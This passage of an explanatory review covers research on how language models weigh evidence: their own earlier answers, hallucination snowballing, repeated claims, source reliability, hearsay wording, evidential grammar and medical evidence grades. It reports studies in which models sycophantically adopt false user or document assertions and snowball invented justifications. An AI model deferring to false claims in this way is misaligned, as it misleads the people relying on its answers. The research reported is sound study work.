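| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Is the claim true? (no documents) | The correct verdict |
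| Thakur and colleagues | Can the documents or stored knowledge support an answer? | The correct answer |

One way to avoid the disagreement is to test models on facts they cannot have learned in training. Thakur and colleagues wrote 300 questions about additions to the video game Minecraft that its wiki documented only after a cut-off date, and let the models search only the older pages. One question asked how much protection copper horse armour gives. The older pages listed armour made of leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that it would need information on whether copper armour existed. Qwen3 32B said that the item did not exist and gave no protection, taking its absence from the older pages as proof.

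In 38 of 40 comparisons across 27 models, some tested in two modes, a single search made models significantly more likely to admit they lacked the answer. In 30 of the 40, letting them search again when they judged the results insufficient made them less likely to admit it than a single search did. Newer and larger models were not reliably better at this. A stricter prompt, which allowed answers only from the documents, led models to decline many questions they could have answered.

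## Earlier answers and repeated claims

Suppose a user asks a model about Ana's refund, and the claim that the concert was cancelled appears in the model's first answer, in the user's reply and in a web page that the user pasted in. If the model repeats the claim, its answer will be consistent with everything said so far, but whether the claim has any support depends on where each of the three statements came from.

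A user's statement that a venue has closed is evidence if they walked past and saw it closed, but adds almost none if they are guessing from a refund. The model's own first answer normally adds nothing, because it came from the weights and prompt the model already has. It does add something when it preserves earlier work, such as the result of a long calculation or a fact from a document that is no longer in the prompt. Repeating a claim adds evidence only if the later statements are at least partly independent of the first.

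Bayes' rule gives the exact amount:

new odds = old odds × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

Suppose the odds that the concert has been cancelled are 1 to 1. An employee of the venue, who is right 80 per cent of the time, reports a cancellation. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Someone then pastes in a copy of the report. The copy would read the same whether or not the employee was right, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If the second report instead comes from another employee, who checked independently and is equally reliable, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

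The copy and the independent report might be identical word for word. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that uses only the reports can always tell the two cases apart. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that the second report is a copy should use a ratio of 0.9/0.6, which gives odds of 6 to 1. Bara defines a new report Z as adding nothing to the reports R if I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, meaning that someone who has R learns nothing more about the unknown fact Θ from Z.

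### A model's own first answer

People usually remember what they have just answered, but a language model has access to its first answer only if the answer is in the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, 2025) used this difference to isolate the effect of having given an answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from another model, invented by the researchers, with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

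The two versions of the second prompt differ only in whether they show the first answer, so any difference in the results comes from showing that answer. The table shows how often the model changed its answer. The figure for blank advice with the answer hidden can be calculated from the others.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
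| Agrees | close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Keeping an answer when nothing new has come up is sensible, but becoming more confident in it is a mistake. When the advice was blank, the model's confidence in its first answer rose by an average of 21 percentage points if it could see that answer, as if the answer were further evidence, and hardly changed if it could not.

It also gave too much weight to disagreement. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, while agreeing advice had about 1.1 times the correct effect. On a two-option question, a Bayesian should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than their own confidence. Gemma switched much more readily:

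| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian switches if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Disagreement from an adviser with 50 per cent accuracy is not evidence, because the adviser does no better than a coin toss. When the advice opposed the model's first answer, showing the model that answer brought its confidence closer to the Bayesian value, but only because two errors partly cancelled out.

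Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying the answer it saw. On easy questions about which of two numbers was even, they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the displayed answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when they displayed its real answer, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. In another version of the latitude test, they told the model that the displayed answer came from a different model of similar size. Displaying the answer then made no significant difference. The evidence warrants the reverse, because only another model's answer could contain new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them, but all these models are now old.

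### Hallucination snowballing

A model's first answer can also shape the reasons it gives for that answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685, and when asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. The factorisation is consistent with the first answer but is not evidence for it, because a model that has already answered "not prime" is likely to offer a factorisation whether or not one exists.

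The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" more than 95 per cent of the time, before working through the steps the question required. In a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of the false claims in its own explanations, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. These figures may somewhat overstate the models' ability, since all the claims were false and a model inclined to say "no" would also have done well. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models much more accurate, but about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers involved snowballing.

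Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in longer answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely. The ratio rose because the rate of unsupported claims after supported ones fell sharply, from 74 to 29 per cent. The figures imply that the rate after unsupported claims also fell, from about 80 to 50 per cent. The larger models were therefore more reliable overall, contrary to Chakrabarti's conclusion, but they recovered less well from a mistake than their general accuracy would suggest.

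Later findings conflict on whether extended reasoning solves the problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that mistakes earlier in a long task made further mistakes more likely, even in large models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each step did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the prompt was wrong. But *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b tentatively guessing that a researcher received an honour in 2005, then inventing details to support the guess. Reasoning probably helps more when a model can work out the answer again than when it needs a fact it does not have.

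However, being able to recompute an answer does not always keep a model from being misled by earlier mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that failed attempts at a problem biased new attempts towards similar errors, even when the prompt labelled the old attempts as incorrect. Frontier models were also affected, but less. *TuringSpace* (2026) found that models solving visual puzzles often misread the screen in their first steps and then made up evidence for the misreading, even though the actual evidence was on the screen throughout.

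### What users and documents assert

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a user who disagrees with a model may have found a real flaw, so giving way is not always a mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving further towards a user's belief than its value as evidence justifies.

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and mathematics. They put one or two assertions before each question, such as a statement from a user or a document that a particular answer was correct. In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, documents had more influence than users on whether the model answered correctly. Post-training strengthened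 this preference. In the Llama family, the ratio of user influence to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85. The preference almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the stock wording with assertions that fitted the context of each question.

When their own answer was wrong and the assertion was right, the models adopted the assertion 78 to 90 per cent of the time on average, depending on the source and the question set. When their own answer was right and the assertion was wrong, they kept their answer only 31 to 41 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable" because these models accepted good and bad information alike.

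The test mainly measures how well a model uses its parametric knowledge to check assertions in the prompt. The results do not show that the models gave those assertions too much weight, because the prompts did not indicate how reliable the user or the document was, or which assertions were true. A model that assigned a 70 per cent probability to its own answer and a 90 per cent probability to a document being right would be justified in accepting true and false assertions alike.

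Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compared models with a Bayesian standard instead. They described how a model responds to a suggested answer with an equation:

log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + effect of the suggestion

The exponent w sets how much weight a model gives its prior odds, which compare the suggested answer with an alternative. Under Bayes' rule w is 1, because new evidence does not make the old evidence count for less. On arithmetic questions, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models measured. With w at 0.4, a model that began with odds of 16 to 1 against the suggested answer would treat them as about 3 to 1 against, even before counting the suggestion as evidence for that answer.

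As with snowballing, the models also relied on claims that they could recognise as false. On logic problems, they adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the suggestions that they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them separately.

Training can make models more resistant to false assertions, but also less likely to accept helpful corrections. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on examples with correct, incorrect and conflicting assertions, the model kept its correct answers against false assertions 67 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent, but its acceptance of helpful corrections fell from 92 to 65 per cent. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* gives a possible reason: sycophancy and useful updating rely on some of the same components inside a model.

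To separate deference from a response to evidence, *BASIL* (2025) attributes the same prediction first to an unnamed third party and then to the user. If neither version indicates what the person knows, a bigger shift towards the user's prediction is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

### The same claim several times

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether repetition could outweigh a model's preference for one source over another. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or organisation, such as a date of birth. The models could not have learned the answer in training, and the researchers made both versions equally plausible. On average, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

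The researchers then set one table from a government source against a social media claim presented in three ways. The last column gives the average change in preference, in percentage points, compared with a single table from one social media user.

| Social media claim | Sources | Copies of the table | Models preferred | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same user, two tables | 1 | 2 | social media | 30 |
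| Two users, two tables | 2 | 2 | social media | 34 |
| Two users, one table | 2 | 1 | government | 6 |

The results depended mostly on how many times the table appeared. If they had depended only on the number of sources, repeating the same user's table would have had no effect, and the two ways of presenting two users would have had equal effects.

Telling the models to consider the sources' credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect by 78 to 79 per cent. They acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in this simple setting. The models had to answer immediately, so the experiment does not show what they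 would do if they could reason first.

The effect also varies between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that repeating a statement raised Qwen2.5 7B's rating of its truth by 1.01 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.10, but had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's. Repetition raised Qwen's ratings of importance even more, so its higher truth ratings may reflect a general response to familiar text.

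The strongest recent models can account for repetition accurately if told where the reports came from. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about an unknown fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time, and the prompt explained how much reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities within 0.001 of the Bayesian answer in all but one or two of 2,976 cases.

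Other models counted copies as new evidence. When a source's three reports always agreed because they carried the same information, they should have counted as one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them as 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5 32B as 3.4, and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. Starting from even odds, one report should move the odds to just under 2 to 1, but Gemma's weighting would move them to about 30 to 1. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, whereas Haiku had its reasoning mode switched off and the two open-weight models had none, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

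Instructing models to count each source only once works only in some cases. It helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction and ignored real evidence.

Opus and Sol also depended on the figures in the prompt. In a follow-up test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence between reports in words instead of numbers. Opus then came within 0.001 of the original answer in only 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. Expecting an exact match was no longer fair, since the models lacked the numbers needed to calculate the answer. But ordinary documents rarely include such figures, so a model usually has to judge from the text, or from a record of each report's origin, whether it has two reports or the same report twice.

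## Conflicting reports from unequal sources

When two independent reports contradict each other, a reader has to decide how far to trust each source. The evidence logics described earlier don't help, because they don't record how reliable a witness is. People usually judge a report by the source's track record, how the source came to know the claim, or how the source words it. Several experiments from 2026 changed one of these while keeping the claim the same.

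Bayes' rule can take sources' track records into account. Suppose one employee reports that a binder is in the upper cabinet and another reports that it is in the lower one. The first was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the second in 4 of 8. If these rates are their true accuracies, the first report has a likelihood ratio of (7/8)/(1/8) = 7. The second has a ratio of (4/8)/(4/8) = 1, so it provides no evidence either way. Someone who started with even odds should end at 7 to 1 in favour of the upper cabinet. Eight reports are a small sample, and a common correction, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, lowers the odds to 4 to 1. If the track records were swapped, the same odds would favour the lower cabinet.

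### Swapping two track records

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used this kind of swap to test 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios. The scenarios concern details such as where an object is, who has a task or which version of a file is current. Each scenario produced 48 requests, so each model answered 24,000.

One of the scenarios is about the binder. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, and two sources later disagree about where it is. In one version, the source that points to the upper cabinet has the 7-out-of-8 record and its rival has the 4-out-of-8 record. In the other version, the researchers exchange the two records and change nothing else. For each version they ask two questions:

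- Which source had the higher proportion of correct reports? The model can name either source, or answer that they were equal or that there is too little information.
- Which location does the evidence better support at 14:00? The model has to choose one of the two cabinets.

The model answers each question in a new session, so naming the better source cannot remind it to use that information in its final choice. The effect of the swap is the change in how often the model chooses the lower cabinet:

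swap effect = P(lower | its source has the better record) − P(lower | its source has the worse record)

A model that always sides with the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that makes the same choices in both versions scores 0. These are the results for the 300 most closely matched scenarios:

| Model | Named the more reliable source | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
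| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All seven models could almost always identify the more reliable source, but this is very weak evidence that they used its reliability in their choices. Qwen3.8-27B was in a similar position to Alfred, who had good evidence for a claim but didn't base his belief on it.

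The 99.5 per cent also overstates its ability to compare sources. It recognised that two sources were equally reliable in only 0.3 per cent of cases when both had been right 7 times out of 8, and in 3 per cent when both had been right 4 times out of 8. GPT-6 Sol recognised both kinds of tie 99 per cent of the time.

The final choice has no single right answer, so the swap effect measures how much the track records influence a model, not whether its choices are correct. If binders rarely move, the trusted record from 10:00 may outweigh even a source with a good history, and a sensible person could choose the same cabinet in both versions. A forced choice also hides changes in confidence. A model that went from 95 to 60 per cent sure of the upper cabinet would have responded strongly to the swap, but its swap effect would be zero.

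When the researchers added a trusted record of the location at 14:00, which settled the conflict, both Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol answered correctly every time. Both models can therefore use decisive evidence, but they differ in how they handle unresolved conflicts. Some of this difference may come from the settings. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in the models they ran themselves, including the Qwen models, but used the providers' settings for the commercial ones.

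### Lineage, time and order

A report's evidence lineage is the path from the original observation to the report that reaches the model. Two messengers who relay the same observation provide only one piece of evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models account for this. They added a second messenger who relayed the same record as the first, then gave the second messenger a separate record.

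They also changed the time the reports described. A report about 08:00 is older than the trusted record from 10:00, so it should have much less influence on a question about 14:00 than a report about 12:00. Finally, they reordered the paragraphs but kept the times the same. The table shows how far each change moved the models' choices, in percentage points. A negative figure for paragraph order means the model favoured whatever came last.

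| Model | Second messenger, same record | Separate record instead | Event at 12:00 instead of 08:00 | Paragraph order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.3 | 20.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.7 | 58.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.7 | 27.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.7 | 35.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −1.3 | 42.3 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

We can judge some of these changes without right answers to the individual questions. Paragraph order is not evidence about a binder, so it should have no effect, and Qwen3.5-27B's 44-point response is a clear fault. A second messenger with the same record should also have almost no effect, and in these six models the effect was below 10 points. This is better than in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, where copies of a table often outweighed a more reliable source. One likely reason is that these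 prompts stated which record each message came from. GPT-6 Sol did well on both counts, but its choices moved by 23 points when a single messenger repeated a report.

The models also differ in which information they use. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to independent evidence and hardly at all to track records. A model's response to one kind of information can also vary between sets of scenarios. Separate records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points here, but by only 0.7 points in another set where the researchers also varied the quality of the evidence and the reliability of both sources. GPT-5.4's response was about the same in both sets.

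### Telling the model what to weigh

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models give more weight to track records by adding text just before the final question. None of the additions contained new evidence. The table gives the swap effect across all 500 scenarios.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
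| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The arranged facts and a weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The principle was an instruction to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and not to count copies as separate support or rely on the order of the text. It didn't recommend either answer, but it named the factor that the swap tests, so some of the increase comes from the models following an instruction. The increase still shows that the two larger models could use the track records but usually didn't unless told to.

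Qwen3.5-9B ignored the track records throughout, although the principle did raise the effect of separate records from 36 to 58 points. Restating the facts doesn't work for every large model either. In a separate test, adding the exact number of correct reports for each source raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points but left Qwen3.8-27B's at zero.

The added text also made the two larger models less sensitive to paragraph order. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of order fell from 42 to 7 points when the researchers restated the facts. But irrelevant text alone reduced it to 16 points. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on evidence.

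### "Someone said that"

Most reports come without a track record, and the wording may be the only clue to where a claim came from. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared two ways of giving a model the same information. For instance, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. The prompt might introduce that news with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that".

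Jhang took the test items from an existing collection in which people had written one sentence that makes a hypothesis more likely and another that makes it less likely. Each model gave a probability for the hypothesis without any new sentence, then after each sentence in each wording, always in a new session. The study covers 15 configurations, meaning a model with particular settings, and each worked through 120 or 240 hypotheses. If p₀ is the starting probability, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities after the strengthening and weakening sentences, the average movement in the expected direction is:

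movement = ½ × [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½ × (p₊ − p₋)

After the "you learned" wording, the probability moved by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in every configuration. After "someone said", the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the 15 configurations. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the difference was too small to be reliable, and Qwen3.5-4B, where there was no reduction. The table shows five of the configurations. A reversal is an update that moves the probability in the wrong direction.

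| Model | Movement, "you learned" | Reduction with "someone said" | Reversals, "you learned" | Reversals, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

Jhang makes no claim about whether these movements are too large or too small, because the collection records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. Probability theory does relate the two wordings to each other, however. If a report of U matters to the hypothesis only because it makes U more probable, then:

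movement after the report / movement after learning U = [P(U | report) − P(U)] / [1 − P(U)]

In the 13 configurations, the "someone said" wording reduced the movement by between 11 and 37 per cent, so this ratio was between 0.63 and 0.89. If U had a probability of 25 per cent before anyone mentioned it, the models behaved as if an anonymous remark raised it to between 72 and 92 per cent. That is a lot of trust in an unnamed speaker, but it may be reasonable when the remark is an ordinary detail about a scene and nobody has a motive to lie. If U was more probable to begin with, the same ratio would imply less trust in the speaker, because the remark would have added less.

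Reversals became more common with "someone said" in all seven configurations for which Jhang compares the rates. Jhang concludes that reporting a claim changes the direction of the movement and doesn't just shrink it. This may be because people often say "someone said" when they doubt a claim, and the models learned to treat the phrase as a sign of doubt.

But random variation could produce the same pattern. When Jhang gave OLMo-2 the same prompt twice, the answers differed by almost 8 points on average. If the true movement gets smaller and the random variation stays the same, more answers will land on the wrong side of the starting point by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were more stable, but its increase in reversals was only about 6 updates out of 240.

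Some individual cases are harder to explain as chance. One scene showed two college football players during a game, and the weakening sentence was that all the players were 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B initially gave the hypothesis a probability of 80 per cent. The probability fell to 0 when the prompt presented the players' age as something learned, and rose to 100 when someone had said it. Jhang interprets this as the model dismissing a claim that doesn't fit the scene. But dismissing the claim should have left the probability near 80 per cent, so the model may have treated the remark as evidence for the opposite. Jhang found this example by looking through the results afterwards, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

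The models may also be less certain about hearsay. Jhang asked them for five estimates of the same probability, each with a weight. In 9 of the 15 configurations, the estimates drew closer together after a "you learned" update and were further apart when the same information came from "someone". The wider spread is consistent with less certainty, although the differences were small.

Naming the source would help a model judge a claim, provided the model can distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Jhang cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models were close to chance at this and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

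### Languages that mark how the speaker knows

English speakers can say "he played soccer" without indicating how they know. Speakers of some languages have to add an evidential, a grammatical marker of the basis for a statement. In *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"*, Šekrst gives an example from Tuyuca, which is spoken in Colombia and Brazil. The five sentences below all mean "he played soccer" and differ only in the verb ending.

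| Tuyuca | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|
| díiga apé-wi | saw him play |
| díiga apé-ti | heard the game but didn't see it |
| díiga apé-yi | saw traces, such as footprints in the grass |
| díiga apé-yigɨ | heard about it from someone |
| díiga apé-hĩyi | assumes it from knowing his habits |

An evidential indicates a reason, which a hedge such as "probably" does not. It is closer to the justification term in t:F, but it gives only the type of reason. For example, someone who uses the fourth ending doesn't reveal who told them or whether that person is usually right. Šekrst points out that in many of these languages, "I saw it" carries more weight than "I heard it from another person". This is a good general rule, but an official announcement can be better evidence than a glimpse of something in the dark.

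In Turkish, the choice of evidential also seems to depend on how much the speaker trusts the source. Turkish has two common past-tense endings, -DI and -mIş (the capitals stand for sounds that change to fit the word). *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means "Ahmet saw Ali" and usually suggests that the speaker witnessed it. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means "Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali."

Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that reported information from someone else. Some sentences cited a generally trusted source, as in "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …", and others cited a less trusted one, such as the lady next door. Among answers that used one of the two endings, -DI made up 67.7 per cent after trusted sources and 51.8 per cent after less trusted ones. Because the speakers had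 witnessed nothing in either case, the difference of about 16 points suggests that the endings also express how strongly the speaker stands behind the claim.

The researchers then gave ten language models 200 such sentences in three formats: completing the sentence freely, completing it in the past tense, and choosing between two given words. With free completion, many answers used neither ending. Gemma 3 27B used -DI more often after trusted sources in all three formats, by 10 to 13 points. Orbita, a model adapted for Turkish, used -DI less often after trusted sources with free completion, by 14 points, but not in the other two formats. When choosing between two words, eight of the ten models picked -DI more often after trusted sources. None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for testing several models.

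Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that there is a clear gap between people and language models. This seems right for most of the ten models, which responded weakly or inconsistently, but less so for the best ones. When choosing between two words, Gemma 2 9B changed its use of -DI by 16 points, about as much as the native speakers did. The researchers also scored the models' choices, counting -DI as correct after trusted sources and -mIş as correct after the others. They describe most of the scores, which were between 50 and 58 per cent, as close to chance. But the native speakers' answers would score only 58 per cent by the same rule, so a low score doesn't show that a model uses the endings differently from people. The models were also fairly small, and the strongest current systems might do better.

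### Which wordings persuade a model

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) compared a much wider range of English wordings. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a false alternative and worded each alternative in 19 ways, producing 65,778 false statements. For example, they could present the claim that London is the capital of France as something the user's brother believes, the user has heard, or the World Factbook supposedly reports.

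After each statement, the model answered two separate questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. The researchers counted it as accepting the false claim only if it answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. They left out facts that a model got wrong without the statement, and measured how often it was persuaded:

context-following rate = false claims accepted / (false claims accepted + true answers kept)

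They tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and analysed the 16 that knew enough of the facts. They then ranked the wordings by how persuasive they were to each model and averaged the ranks. These wordings ranked significantly higher or lower than chance:

| More persuasive | Less persuasive |
|---|---|
| Speaking as if to a child | Counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, …") |
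| Commands ("Remember that …") | Someone's belief ("My brother believes …") |
| Formal language | Weak commitment ("might be") |
| Appeals to authority | Questions ("Isn't London …?") |
| Suppositions ("Suppose …") | |
| Emotional appeals | |

Some of this ranking matches the strength of the evidence. A reference book is normally a better source than someone's brother, and "might be" is a weaker claim than "is". But some of the most persuasive wordings told the model to remember something or addressed it like a child, and neither gives it a reason to think the claim is true.

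The results for suppositions and counterfactuals are harder to interpret. A model that reads "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then answers that it is may only be following the user's instruction. A counterfactual sentence doesn't assert that London is the capital, so a model that isn't persuaded by it has understood it correctly. The ranks also show which wordings persuaded the models more, but not by how much.

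Larger Llama and Gemma models generally accepted fewer false claims than smaller ones. Du and colleagues suggest that larger models may store more knowledge and so be harder to persuade. Models trained to follow instructions also usually accepted fewer false claims than base models, though Qwen3-8B was an exception.

Every statement was false and the models already knew the right answers, so a model that ignored all users would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore measures resistance to false claims more than the ability to tell good sources from bad ones. A test of that ability would also need true statements that the models didn't already know, some from reliable sources and some from unreliable ones.

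## Medical evidence grades, encoded and stated

Medicine has formal systems for grading how well evidence supports a claim, which gives researchers a standard for testing language models. The US Preventive Services Task Force, or USPSTF, is a panel that grades screening tests, preventive medicines and other services for people without symptoms. It judges the size of a service's net benefit, meaning its benefits minus its harms, and how certain the evidence makes that judgement. The two together determine the grade:

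| Certainty | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | No benefit, or net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

An I grade means the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms. In the United States, insurers must cover services graded A or B at no cost to the patient, as AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) explains.

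Only the level of certainty measures how well the evidence supports a claim. The letter grade combines that certainty with the size of the benefit, so a poor grade doesn't necessarily mean weak evidence. The Task Force gives a D only when it is at least moderately certain that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good.

A grade can also change because the evidence has changed, even when the treatment's effects presumably have not. In 2016 the Task Force recommended daily low-dose aspirin, with a grade of B, to prevent a first heart attack or stroke in people in their fifties at raised risk, according to ConsultantLive's *USPSTF releases updated recommendations on aspirin use for primary prevention*. USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) lowered the grade to C for people aged 40 to 59 at raised risk, and gave a D for starting aspirin at 60 or older.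 In the pooled trials, low-dose aspirin reduced the odds of a non-fatal heart attack by 12 per cent but raised the odds of major bleeding in the digestive tract by 58 per cent. The Task Force also no longer considered the evidence adequate to show that aspirin prevents colorectal cancer.

### Medical reversals

Even a practice that doctors consider well supported can turn out not to work. A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trial reports. About 1,640 of those trials tested an established practice, and roughly a quarter of these ended in a reversal. The share among all established practices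 may well be lower, since researchers have more reason to test a practice they doubt. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar search of leading cancer journals, found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials.

One of the 396 concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots in stroke patients' legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 per cent of those with stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5 per cent of those without. The officially backed claim that the stockings prevent clots was probably false.

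The stockings had official backing, but few trials had tested them in people who had just had a stroke. Herrera-Perez and colleagues point out that doctors adopt many practices because of non-randomised data or because the biology makes them plausible. A heart trial shows that plausible treatments can do harm. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death, so one might expect drugs that suppress them to save lives. But according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7 per cent of patients taking either of two such drugs died, compared with 3.0 per cent of those taking a placebo.

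### Reading a grade and asking for one

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether language models register how strong the evidence for a medical claim is, and whether they can state it. The study used 45,134 claims from six public sources. Four of the sources provided a basis for grading, which allowed Tayebi Arasteh to put 20,611 claims on a common scale of high, moderate, low and very low:

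| Source | Graded claims | Basis for the grade | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | automatic estimate of the trial's risk of bias | moderate to very low |
| Medical reversals | 395 | apparent strength before the reversal | high |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | strength of the panel's finding | high to low |
| USPSTF | 122 | letter grade | all four |

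The study covered 22 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them and inspect their activations. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training and four had training in step-by-step reasoning. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Each model processed every claim, and Tayebi Arasteh recorded its activations at the claim's last token. The probe gives each grade k its own set of weights, w_k, and a constant, b_k. It multiplies the activations h by those weights, adds up the results, and converts the totals for the four grades into probabilities:

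P(grade k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · h + b_j)

Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on 14,425 graded claims, used another 3,093 to choose the layer where it worked best, and tested it on the remaining 3,093. The language model's weights stayed fixed.

In a separate prompt, each model had to rate the strength of the evidence for the claim as "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low". One version of the prompt had no examples, and the other had two for each grade.

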